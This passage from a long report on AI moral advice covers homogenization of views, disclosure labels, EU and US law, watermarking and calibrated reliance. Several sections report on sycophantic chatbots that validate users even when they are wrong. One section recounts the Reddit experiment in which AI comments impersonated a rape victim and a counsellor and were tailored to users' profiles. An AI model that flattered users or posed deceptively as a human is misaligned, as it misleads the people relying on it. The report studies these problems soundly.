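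- On political violence, its answers differed more from country to country than people's did.

So switching languages doesn't preserve moral variety, although GPT-4o-mini didn't apply one moral outlook to everything. It is a small model from 2024, and choosing a number on a survey scale is very different from giving someone advice about their own life.

An AI model's moral advice may vary more between languages when a case is unclear. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compared one model's moral ratings in nine languages. The ratings differed little between languages when a scenario said outright that an institution had failed, but differed more when the outcome was left uncertain. People usually ask for advice because a case is unclear, so the advice they get may be less uniform across languages than tests with clear-cut cases suggest.

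### How much could a shared adviser reduce variety?

If people did move towards the same advice, their views would become more alike, as a simple model shows. Suppose people rate from 0 to 100 how wrong it would be to break the promise to the uncle, and a shared adviser tells everyone that the answer is 60. Each person moves a fraction *w* of the way towards 60. If *w* is 0.2, someone who started at 20 moves to 28, and someone at 90 moves to 84. The gap between them shrinks from 70 points to 56.

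Every gap between two people shrinks in the same proportion, so the standard deviation, the usual measure of how spread out views are, falls to 1 − *w* of its earlier value, in this case 80%. If everyone consulted the adviser five times and moved a fifth of the way toward its answer each time, the spread would fall to 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of its original value. The adviser's position does not affect this result. An adviser that told everyone 0 would reduce the spread just as much, but would also pull the average down.

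The result changes if the adviser tells different people different things. People have no reason to move if it repeats their own views, and they move apart if it exaggerates those views. Suppose the average view is 50 and the adviser gives each person a view 1.5 times as far from the average as their own. Someone at 70 hears 80 and moves a fifth of the way there, to 72. Her distance from the average grows from 20 points to 22, an increase of 10%.

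| What the adviser does | Spread after one round | Spread after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the same view | 80% | 33% |
| Repeats each person's own view | 100% | 100% |
| Exaggerates each person's distance from the average by half | 110% | 161% |

The table assumes that everyone consults the adviser, moves by the same fraction and keeps the change, and nothing else affects their views. The value of 0.2 is an illustration, not an estimate. If only half the population consulted an adviser whose view matched the average, one round would reduce the spread to 91% instead of 80%.

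People may also drift back towards their original views. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) includes this in a model of opinions on a social network, where each person always gives some weight to their original view. If people in the simple model gave 20% weight to their original view in every round, the spread would be about 60% after five rounds and would never fall below 56%. A shared adviser would then make people's views more alike, but they would never fully agree.

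Real chatbots probably fall between the first two rows of the table. GPT-5.5 adapted its suggestions to each person in the donation experiment, so tests that ask a model identical questions probably overstate the similarity of the advice people receive. Sycophancy also makes convergence less likely. And if companies gave their chatbots different principles, their users' views could grow further apart, as happened with the two groups in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues.

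### AI can affect people who never ask it for advice

Tsirtsis and colleagues mainly study AI that edits what people write to one another. They asked nine models from five families to improve or draft social media posts on contested subjects, including abortion, atheism and gun control, without changing the meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts, mostly in similar directions across families. For example, they made posts somewhat more favourable to gun control and less favourable to atheism.

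Small shifts can build up as people respond to edited posts and AI then edits their responses. Suppose the average opinion on a 100-point scale is 50, and AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards 70. At first, the average post reads only 2 points higher. But if people give 20% weight to their original opinion and 80% to the posts they read, and everyone has equal influence, the average opinion eventually settles at about 56. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion never changes and who influences everyone on the network. The result is mathematical, and they did not measure whether real users' opinions moved.

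### Has the variety of views fallen?

The best experiment on this question concerns politics rather than personal morality. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six chatbots, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Most discussed policy proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting and energy, while a control group talked about travel. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation, which averaged about ten minutes.

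About 44% of those who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views, and the six chatbots had similar effects on average opinion. But the spread of people's ratings rose slightly, by about 0.1 points, when it should have fallen if they were moving towards one shared position. These conversations are therefore unlikely to have caused much convergence. The experiment doesn't establish that chatbots make people disagree more, because the rise was not significantly different from the change in the control group (p = 0.07).

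Hewitt and colleagues compared this with four deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss the same proposals in small groups. In those polls, the spread fell by 0.13 points, and the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31. Talking to a chatbot did not narrow that gap. The researchers suggest that the chatbots may have been more likely than political opponents to tell people what they wanted to hear, but they did not test this.

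The evidence that AI makes writing more alike is stronger. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews studies that found style becoming less varied on Reddit and in scientific writing, and links this to the use of LLMs. *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which different chatbots equalled or beat people on individual creative tasks but gave answers that closely resembled one another's. Neither result shows that moral views are converging. For example, two people can ask ChatGPT to polish opposite opinions about euthanasia and post them in the same style.

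Records of real conversations offer more direct evidence. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 through a public website over roughly a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. On their main measure, variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

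Even a consistent fall would have been hard to interpret, because the measure reflects which topics people raise, not their views on them. If more users start asking about divorce, their messages become more alike, even if they disagree about whether it is wrong. To demonstrate moral homogenization, researchers would need to ask many people the same moral questions over months or years and show that views converged more among those who used AI advisers than among comparable people who didn't, which none of these studies did.

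### Could feedback fix current views in place?

LLMs learn from what people write, and people learn from LLMs. Qiu and colleagues argue that this loop could entrench beliefs, including false ones. In their mathematical model, people gather their own imperfect evidence about some quantity. An AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, which each person treats as independent evidence. But the report already includes their own earlier belief, so they count it twice and become too confident. The AI then learns from this overconfidence and passes it on to everyone else.

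Whether the error dies out depends on how many users there are, how much weight the AI gives each user's belief, and how much weight each user gives the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting someone else's belief as much as one's own. If the product of these three numbers is greater than 1, confidence grows faster than the evidence justifies, and the group becomes certain of a false answer. With 100 users, this happens if both weights are just over 0.1.

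That condition is easy to meet if the AI gives each person the same weight however many users it has. Suppose instead that it gives its 100 users a combined weight of 1, or 0.01 each. The product then exceeds 1 only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, and that fact-checking and sources of AI ability that don't depend on users could counteract the loop. Their model also assumes that there is a true answer and that people keep collecting evidence about it, which fits some moral questions better than others.

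They also simulated the loop with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano playing people with different views on contested subjects, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which summarised all their views. On all four subjects, their views converged near one end of the scale. In the simulated group discussions reported in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), by contrast, an LLM instructed to be neutral pulled like-minded groups away from extreme views and towards balanced ones. Simulations like these show what could happen under particular instructions, and the results seem to depend heavily on those instructions.

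Qiu and colleagues also looked for the loop in the real conversations. If it exists, variety should drop when a company replaces a model with one trained on newer human data. The trend in their main measure turned downwards after each of three such updates. When they followed individual heavy users and adjusted for other factors, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two declines were statistically significant, and the decline in the main measure was not one of them. They call the evidence preliminary because something else may have changed at about the same time as the models.

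### Would it be bad if people agreed more?

Some moral variety isn't worth keeping. Suppose landlords who refuse tenants because of their race consulted a chatbot and came to think this was wrong. Moral views would become more alike, and it is hard to see what anyone would have lost. Deliberative polls also reduce the spread of opinion, and many people see them as a model of good democratic discussion. Hewitt and colleagues found that chatbots tended to move average opinion in the same direction as the polls had. They take this as a sign that the chatbots' influence is broadly beneficial, but acknowledge that chatbots may change minds in different ways than discussion does.

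The main argument on the other side is that groups need disagreement to find their mistakes. Suppose a moral question has a right answer, and 101 people each have a 60% chance of getting it right, independently of one another. A majority vote would be right about 98% of the time, because individual errors tend to cancel out. If all 101 instead adopt the answer of an adviser that is right 80% of the time, each person becomes more reliable, but the majority is right only 80% of the time because they all make the same mistakes.

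This calculation assumes that people make independent mistakes, but prejudice is a shared mistake. If a common prejudice gave each person a 40% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 2% of the time, and everyone would do much better to follow the adviser. Convergence therefore helps most where people share a bias that the adviser lacks, and does the most harm where their errors differ or the adviser has learned their bias.

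Disagreement also matters after a mistake has become widespread. Qiu and colleagues give slavery as an example of a harmful belief that a society can converge on. A chatbot trained on the writing of a society that accepted slavery would probably have defended it, and the minority who disagreed would have been best placed to correct it. If the chatbot's advice had persuaded them, later models would have had even less dissent to learn from.

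Some moral differences are not errors. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) warns against making models converge on a single answer, because the right balance between competing values can depend on relationships and culture. One family may treat a deal between relatives as sacred, while in another the uncle would be embarrassed to learn that his niece had given up $100 for him. An adviser who told both sellers the same thing would be wrong about one of them, even if their moral principles were the same.

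A shared adviser can give people different views. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers who compared GPT-4 with The Ethicist, told Knowledge at Wharton that people could ask an AI how a liberal, a conservative or the pope would handle a dilemma, and that this might help them overcome some of their divisions. Russo and colleagues tried to add variety by prompting models with sets of values sampled from those that people mention on each topic. This increased the variety of values in the models' explanations by 13.1%, and they report that it improved the match with human judgments by 64.3%.

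Simply asking a model to play different people has worked less well. When Russo and colleagues gave models an age and gender to adopt, their answers matched human judgments slightly worse than the answers of ordinary GPT models did. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) assigned an early LLM random combinations of age, gender, religion, ethnicity and education, and the model gave the same verdict on the bridge dilemma every time. Newer models can imitate different viewpoints better, but Sourati and colleagues cite evidence that the imitations often capture only a group's average opinion and sometimes an outsider's stereotype of the group. If a seller asks a model what the pope would say about her laptop, the answer may reflect how other people write about Catholics more than it reflects Catholic ethics.

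## Does saying that the adviser is an AI protect people?

Someone who asks a chatbot for moral advice knows that an AI is answering, but other readers of AI moral advice may not. Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring disclosure, which means telling people that an AI wrote the advice. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the aim is to help people avoid relying too much on an AI and adjust how much they trust it.

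A label saying that the adviser is an AI can protect people only if someone attaches it and readers notice it, believe it, and change how much weight they give the advice because of it. Experiments are a good test of the last step because the researchers attach the label themselves and nearly everyone notices and believes it, but in ordinary life the label is often missing.

### Do people notice and believe the label?

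In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 UK adults discussed one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot that argued for one side. Some of them saw an "AI-generated" label on a card before the chat and on a banner throughout it, and 97.8% of this group remembered the label afterwards. In the group that saw no label, 29.5% wrongly remembered seeing one. The label gave people almost no new information, because 98–99% of people in every group, including the unlabelled one, knew they had talked to an AI.

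Most people who open ChatGPT already know that they are using an AI. A label is more informative on a text that could have come from anyone. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed Americans policy messages that GPT-4o had written. Of those who saw no label, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest weren't sure. When the researchers said that an AI had written it, 94.6% believed them.

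A label that says "human" is harder to believe than one that says "AI", at least in live chat. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, everyone believed the AI label, but only 64% believed the human one. Similarly, only 60% of the human advisers believed that the person asking for advice was human.

Readers may also draw the wrong conclusion when there is no label. Suppose an AI wrote half of the advice on a forum, and 60% of the AI advice carries a label. Of every 100 pieces of advice, 70 have no label, and an AI wrote 20 of those. A reader who assumes that a human wrote any advice without a label will be wrong 29% of the time. If 90% of the AI advice carried a label, she would be wrong only 9% of the time, but she might be less alert to the AI advice that still had no label.

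### Does the label change how much weight people give the advice?

In July 2024, Gallegos and colleagues tested whether labelling a message as AI-written changes how much it persuades people. Each of 1,601 people read a message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers attributed the same text to an "expert AI model" or a human policy expert, or named no author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference. Given the margin of error, the AI label could still have reduced the effect by up to about a fifth compared with no label. People may have reacted to the word "expert" as much as to "AI", so a plainer or more sceptical label might work differently.

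Older experiments gave mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them, and another in which people thought less of the AI as a source but were just as willing to use its advice. These results don't necessarily conflict, because how persuasive people find a text can differ from how much it influences them.

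Most of the later experiments used conversations. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. The conversations reduced people's confidence in the belief about equally whether the researchers had introduced GPT-4o as an AI or as an "expert". The researchers never said outright that the expert was human, and about a fifth of the people in that group suspected it was an AI.

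Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, did find a difference. Their chatbot argued against conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Confidence in the theory fell by 7 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. However, the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. They had similar starting beliefs to the rest, but may have been less trusting, and the AI group still contained people like them.

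The last experiment in the table is the closest to moral advice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that always took their side. Some saw a banner above the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human". The banner had no detectable effect on how much people trusted the chatbot, how far they thought they were in the right, or whether they meant to repair the relationship.

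| Experiment | Subject | AI label compared with | Effect of the AI label on persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Four US policies | No label | 0.1 points more (not significant) |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Four US policies | Human expert | 1.0 points less (not significant) |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | 60 UK policy issues | No label | 0.1 points more (not significant) |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other unsupported beliefs | "Expert" | No significant difference |
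| Ballot and colleagues | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Human | 5.9 points less (significant) |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | People's own conflicts | No label | No significant difference |

These results fit the earlier experiments on moral advice, in which naming ChatGPT as the adviser lowered people's ratings of it but didn't detectably reduce its influence. The one study that is a clear exception compared an AI label with a false claim that the chatbot was human. It had no unlabelled group, so it can't show what would happen if a law added labels to text that now has none.

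Even if a label did reduce persuasion, it might not protect people. The chatbot in the study by Ballot and colleagues was right about COVID-19, so people who gave its arguments less weight kept more of their false belief. To protect people, a label would have to reduce the influence of bad advice more than that of good advice, and the words "written by AI" don't help a reader tell the two apart.

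### Saying what the AI is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed a third group the same AI label and the chatbot's actual instructions. These participants learned which side it would argue for, how it would try to persuade them, and that it had been told to hide this. Their views moved by 6.3 points, compared with 12.6 in the group with no label and 13.1 in the group with the label alone.

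A vaguer warning can also work. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that people can prompt LLMs to persuade or manipulate, and that an LLM may present only one side of an issue. Chatbots then argued about housing or other political subjects. The warning cut the change in people's views by about 48%, or roughly two points on a 100-point scale. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference, and the warning didn't significantly reduce general trust in AI.

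Ibrahim and colleagues tried something similar on personal conflicts, with much less success. One banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and another added that this can harm relationships and well-being. The warnings made people trust the chatbot a little less and less inclined to use it again, but did not reliably make them less sure that they were in the right or more willing to make amends. A small benefit is still possible, since the margin of error includes a drop of up to a fifth of a standard deviation in people's sense of being in the right.

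One possible reason for the difference is that the political chatbots mostly argued against what people already thought, so a warning gave people a reason to keep their opinion. The sycophantic chatbot instead told people they had behaved well, so taking the warning seriously would have meant giving up a flattering conclusion. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest other explanations, including that people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. They also found that people felt just as understood and cared for with the warnings as without them.

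If people respond to moral advice according to whether it suits them, warnings will help least when the advice tells them what they want to hear, which is also when it is most likely to be wrong. A laptop seller who wants the $300 might resist a chatbot if she knows it was instructed to make her keep her promise. She is less likely to resist one that agrees with her, even if a banner warns that it agrees with everybody.

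### When another person passes the advice on

All of these experiments put the label where people would see it. If the seller's cousin copies a chatbot's reply into a message, the message won't include any banner shown in the app. A counsellor who uses ChatGPT to draft an email to a client, or a columnist who uses it to answer a reader, also decides whether to mention it. They have some reason not to, because people who value a counsellor's judgment may feel cheated if they learn that the advice came from software.

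The best-known case of undisclosed AI advice happened on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. In April 2025 the forum's moderators announced that University of Zurich researchers had secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there over several months. In some, the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers had another model guess the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts, and tailored the argument to fit.

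In a draft paper, the researchers claimed that their AI-written comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments. They had not randomly assigned posts to human or AI commenters, so part of that gap could come from differences between the posts and comments they compared. The experiment also had no group that knew an AI was writing, so it can't show whether disclosure would have made the comments less persuasive. It does show that undisclosed AI arguments can persuade people on a forum whose members are used to judging arguments.

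The moderators objected that nobody had agreed to take part and that the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The false identities made the deception worse, because readers may have given extra weight to experience the author didn't have. The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that they had checked every comment for harm. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish.

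### What the law requires

The main European rule is Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission has published guidelines explaining how it interprets each duty in the article, but they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

A company that offers a chatbot must design it so that people know, no later than their first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. A line in the terms and conditions isn't enough. The rule has an exception for cases where it is obvious that the chatbot is an AI, but companies can't rely on it for chatbots open to the general public, because children or people with little experience of AI may use them. One clear notice is usually enough, though the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as long conversations with someone in distress or with an AI companion.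 Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

This covers the seller who opens ChatGPT, who probably knew already. It doesn't cover most advice that somebody passes on:

- **A cousin** has no duty to disclose, because the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes.
- **A counsellor** who reviews an AI draft and sends it herself is outside the chatbot rule, because the client is dealing with her and not directly with the AI. A separate rule on published text doesn't apply to private correspondence.
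- **A columnist** has to label AI text only if it informs the public on a matter of public interest. Even then, the duty disappears if somebody has properly reviewed the text and a person or publisher takes editorial responsibility for it.

The guidelines list AI bots on social networks among the systems that must be identified as AI. But the Act exempts AI systems built and used only for scientific research, and the Commission gives the example of a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. An experiment like the one on r/changemyview might therefore be exempt from the duty to disclose, although rules on research ethics would still apply.

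American state laws on chatbots have concentrated on companion chatbots. California's Senate Bill 243, passed in 2025, requires operators to disclose that a companion chatbot is an AI if a reasonable user could think it was human. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors at least every three hours. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires a notice at the start of a conversation with an AI companion and every three hours if the conversation continues. Both laws also require a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Because they apply to the companies that run the chatbots, they too don't cover a person who pastes a chatbot's reply into a message.

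None of these disclosure duties deals specifically with moral advice. A chatbot can comply by announcing that it is an AI and still tell both sides of a quarrel that they did nothing wrong. It doesn't have to disclose how often it contradicts itself, whose values shaped its answers, or what its maker gains if the user comes back.

### Finding AI text that has no label

Article 50 also requires companies to put a hidden, machine-readable mark in text their AI systems generate, and to provide a way of detecting it. An amendment in July 2026 gave companies until 2 December to bring systems already on the market into compliance. If the cousin's chatbot complies, his message may carry a mark even though he doesn't mention using AI. But the Commission doesn't require the mark to be visible to the seller, so she would have to suspect something and run a check to find it.

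Marks in text are also fragile. One method is to divide the vocabulary in half by a secret rule that changes from word to word, and make the chatbot slightly favour one half. Suppose 64% of the chatbot's words come from the favoured half, compared with about 50% of a human's. A 250-word reply then has 160 favoured words, and a human would reach that number by chance less than once in 100,000 replies. A 25-word text message has only 16, which a human would reach about once in nine messages. If the cousin rewrites half of the long reply in his own words, the count drops to about 143, which a human would reach about once in 70 replies.

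A detector strict enough to avoid flagging human writing as AI will miss most AI messages that are short or heavily edited. The Act requires companies to mark AI text only as far as is technically feasible, and they don't have to mark text when an AI has just corrected the grammar. Someone who wants to hide the source can also use a model that leaves no mark. Detection may work for an essay pasted in unchanged, but advice between friends is usually shorter.

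### Reasons to disclose anyway

Gallegos and colleagues point out that labels have purposes besides reducing persuasion. One is consent. The people on r/changemyview had agreed to argue with strangers, but not with software that had studied their past posts. They would have had reason to complain even if every comment had been true and had left their opinions unchanged.

Disclosure also helps people work out who is responsible. If the cousin writes "ChatGPT said this, and I think it's right", the seller knows that the cousin endorses the advice and can ask him why. Under the EU's exception for edited text, a named publisher can similarly take responsibility for the text instead of labelling it. That is reasonable for checking facts, but it doesn't help a reader who wanted to know what a person with experience of the problem would say.

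Knowing a message's purpose can also affect whom people hold responsible. In the study by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, participants who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, but the AI label alone had neither effect.

The strongest reason to say that an adviser is an AI may be that many people want a human one. In the experiment by Meincke and colleagues, people who had not yet seen any advice mostly chose a human expert over an AI. A counsellor who passes off a chatbot's reply as her own makes that choice for her client, who may have been paying for a human's judgment.

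## What helps people give AI moral advice the right weight?

Even when the laptop seller knows that a chatbot wrote a piece of advice, she still has to decide how much weight to give it. She needs calibrated reliance, which means giving advice as much weight as its quality justifies. Researchers can measure this on factual questions by giving people both correct and incorrect AI answers and counting how often they follow each kind. Most moral questions have no agreed answer, so researchers can't sort advice on them into correct and incorrect.

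Moral advice can be sorted by how well it is supported. Two people who disagree about whether to keep a promise not to sell something can still agree that one argument for selling is relevant and complete, and that another skips a step or relies on an invented fact. A workable proxy for calibrated reliance is therefore how much further people move towards a recommendation when it is well supported than when its support is bad or missing.

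### Measuring sensitivity to reasons

The experiment by Landes and colleagues, which compared advice with good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons, provides numbers for trying this out. The table shows how far people moved towards the advice on a 100-point scale, and negative numbers mean they moved away from it.

| Comparison | Shift with the better support | Shift with the worse support | Gap |
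|---|---|---|---|
| Good reasons and no reasons | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| No reasons and absurd reasons | 7 | −7 | 14 |
| Good reasons and absurd reasons | 10 | −7 | 17 |

People were clearly sensitive to absurdity, and their rejection of absurd reasons accounts for 14 of the 17 points in the bottom row. The other three points could be due to chance, so the experiment didn't establish that people were sensitive to support. The bottom row on its own would therefore make people seem better at judging moral advice than the experiment showed.

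The results are similar for subtler faults. In the experiment that introduced faults into an AI's explanations of its moral verdicts, the gap was 0.83 points on a seven-point scale for an invented detail, 0.69 for a contradiction, and only 0.21 for a missing step.

The difference between how far people shift their views after strong arguments and after weak ones can mislead if researchers report it alone. Someone who ignores all advice and someone who accepts all of it both score zero, so researchers also need to report the average shift. People may also seem to respond to good arguments when they just like the conclusion, so a fair test needs strong and weak arguments on both sides of each dilemma. Even a perfect score would show only that people weigh reasons well, since a good argument can still lead to the wrong answer.

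A remedy improves calibration only if it widens the gap between the influence of good reasons and that of bare recommendations. Suppose good reasons move people 10 points and a bare recommendation moves them 7. A warning that halved the influence of all advice would reduce these shifts to 5 and 3.5. People would defer less, but the gap would shrink from 3 points to 1.5. A remedy that reduced the shifts to 9 and 2 would widen the gap to 7. Both would look successful in an experiment that measured only the influence of bare recommendations.

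If responses varied as much as they did in the laptop study, an experiment would need about 3,600 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement that widened the gap by four points.

The main remedies, ordered from the strongest evidence to the weakest, are making the adviser less flattering, making its language less confident, deciding before seeing the advice, comparing several advisers, hearing both sides, teaching ethics and using Socratic questioning. Even for the first few, the evidence is mostly about how much advice influences people, and there is little on whether they give more weight to better advice.

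### A less flattering adviser

Training a chatbot to agree less often with people who are in the wrong would make its agreement better evidence that a user is in the right, even if users read its replies the same way as before.

The best test comes from Cheng and colleagues' randomised experiments on personal disputes, in which people were more likely to apologise after criticism than after affirmation. Changing how an adviser responds can therefore change what people do. The experiments don't show that training can reliably produce a better adviser. They also don't show that the critical version was well calibrated, which matters because a chatbot that criticises everyone is as uninformative as one that affirms everyone.

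The main obstacle is that people like flattering chatbots, and companies train chatbots partly on what users prefer. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter in *Science* about these experiments, describes sycophancy as "a predictable by-product" of such training. A company that makes its chatbot franker may therefore lose users to a competitor that doesn't.

Participants' choices in the study by Park and colleagues suggest that users may accept disagreement more readily from an adviser that shares their values, though the researchers only inferred which decision each participant favoured.

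### Less confident language

If a chatbot sounds equally sure about everything, readers can't use its tone to judge when to rely on it less. In the experiment with damaged explanations of moral verdicts, a confident tone made people less likely to report an error but didn't change how much they agreed with the verdict. Removing false confidence may therefore help people notice errors without changing how much they follow the advice.

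That experiment varied the tone, but a useful statement of uncertainty also has to be accurate. A chatbot that says "I'm not certain" in every reply is no more informative than one that never says it. A reply would help the seller more if it said that the chatbot doesn't know her uncle and that its answer would change if he had already sold his old computer. She could then check whether he had. If the chatbot is instead unsure how much a promise matters compared with $100, it should make clear that no fact about the uncle will settle the question.

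### Deciding before seeing the advice

Someone who writes down her own answer first has to think about the question before reading the chatbot's fluent reply, and she can then see whether the reply changed her mind. Wolff cites earlier research on advice in general that found people give less weight to advice they receive after they have decided.

In Wolff's fourth study, 356 people chose an option in two everyday and two life-and-death moral dilemmas, read two sentences of advice attributed to ChatGPT or an earlier participant, and then chose again. When the advice attributed to ChatGPT opposed their first choice, they switched in 36 of 275 cases (13.1%). They switched in 16.7% of cases when the opposing advice was attributed to an earlier participant, but the difference was not statistically significant.

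The 13% switching rate may overstate people's resistance to the advice, and it isn't directly comparable with the effects in Wolff's earlier studies. In the everyday dilemmas, about 64% of people first chose the unselfish option. Selfish advice from the AI reversed 10.9% of those choices, and unselfish advice reversed 24.5% of the selfish ones. Selfish choices would therefore have risen by about 7 percentage points if everyone had received selfish advice, and fallen by about 9 if everyone had received unselfish advice. The difference between those two outcomes is about 16 points, close to the 19 points in Wolff's second study, where people received the advice before choosing.

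The comparison is rough, because the two studies had different participants and the fourth study used only two everyday dilemmas. A few people also reversed their choice after advice that agreed with it, so some of the 16 points probably reflect ordinary changes of mind. Deciding first may somewhat reduce the influence of AI advice, but these figures are not evidence that it removes most of that influence.

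Wolff also concludes that people who kept their choice still moved towards the advice on a sliding scale, but the analysis can't show this because it includes only cases where the advice opposed the first choice. Everyone who received selfish advice had therefore started out unselfish, and vice versa. On the scale, where higher numbers are more selfish, people told to be selfish averaged about 20 and people told to be unselfish averaged about 65, mostly because the two groups had started with opposite choices.

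Deciding first can also make people too stubborn. Wolff cites a meta-analysis in which people rated advisers who supported their view as more competent and trustworthy. A seller who has already written "take the $300" may look harder for faults in a good argument for keeping her promise. Wolff didn't vary how well the advice was supported, so the study can't show whether deciding first does more to protect people from bad advice than to make them reject good advice.

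### Comparing several advisers

A second adviser may mention something that the first left out, and disagreement between them suggests that the question deserves more thought. But disagreement doesn't necessarily make people examine the reasons. When an AI and a human disagreed about the life-and-death dilemmas in Wolff's third study, the odds that participants would side with the AI were about half as high if the human adviser's photograph showed someone of their own sex. Participants were also less likely to side with the AI if they felt similar to the human, although neither sex nor similarity has any bearing on whether the human's advice was right.

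Agreement between advisers is strong evidence only if they reach their answers independently. In the earlier example, a recommendation to sell from an adviser who is right 70% of the time raised the seller's confidence in selling from 40% to 61%. What a second recommendation to sell adds depends on who gives it:

| Second adviser who also recommends selling | Confidence that she should sell |
|---|---|
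| An equally reliable adviser who judges independently | 78% |
| A chatbot that repeats the first adviser's answer half the time and otherwise judges independently | 67% |
| A chatbot that always repeats the first adviser's answer | 61% |
| A friend who is right only 65% of the time but judges independently | 74% |

Chatbots from different companies learn from much of the same text, and mixing the answers of several models did little to reproduce the range of human verdicts on divisive dilemmas. So the seller may learn more from a slightly less reliable friend than from another chatbot. The two chatbots are also more likely to agree if she describes the uncle to both in the same self-serving words.

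### Hearing both sides

A chatbot can also give the strongest case for each option, which might raise reasons the user hadn't thought of and avoids pushing everyone in one direction. Wolff's conflicting advisers offer some indirect support, because their opposite recommendations had no overall effect on what people chose. But those were two separate advisers who each gave a sentence or two, and a single balanced reply may work differently.

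Giving both sides equal space is misleading when one is much stronger. A person who asks whether to forge a supervisor's signature doesn't need an equally good case for doing it. A balanced answer can also avoid the question. The hard part of the laptop dilemma is deciding whether the promise outweighs the money, and a chatbot that lists five considerations on each side doesn't help the seller decide. It would help her more by giving both cases, saying which seems stronger, and explaining what would change that judgment.

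### Teaching ethics as well as digital skills

Someone can understand how a language model works and still be glad to let it make a difficult choice. For this reason, *Justification optional* suggests that protecting users may take "ethical in addition to digital literacy". It bases this suggestion on how people responded to ChatGPT's advice, but the experiment didn't include any teaching.

The digital half of the proposal has better evidence, but that evidence comes from politics. A short lesson on how people can use chatbots to manipulate others cut political persuasion by about half. Warnings about sycophancy had much less effect on people discussing their own conflicts.

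Wolff's questionnaires give little reason to expect that people with better moral judgment will simply follow AI advice less. People who scored higher on wisdom relied on advice more in the first study. In the third, they followed it less when both advisers agreed, and in the fourth, wisdom made no detectable difference. These results concern existing traits and may tell us little about the effects of an ethics course. A useful course would teach people to notice gaps in an argument rather than to follow advice less often. For example, they might learn to notice that an argument about a fair market price leaves out whether a promise is still binding. Researchers could test whether students who took the course responded more to complete arguments than to incomplete ones.

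### Socratic questioning

A Socratic adviser gives the user less to defer to, but the arguments for it are mainly philosophical. Landes and colleagues discuss it only as a proposal, and their experiments used advisers that made recommendations.

Testing a Socratic chatbot would require a different version of the measure, because an adviser that recommends nothing can't pull people towards a recommendation. Researchers could let some people discuss a dilemma with a Socratic chatbot and others with an ordinary one. Later, everyone would read strong and weak arguments about a new dilemma without help. If the Socratic group were better at telling the strong arguments from the weak ones, the questioning would have taught them something that carried over to the new dilemma.

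Landes and colleagues doubt that AI moral advisers will attract many users, because many people say they dislike the idea. A chatbot that answers a tired person's question with more questions may attract even fewer.

### What AI companies' rules ask for

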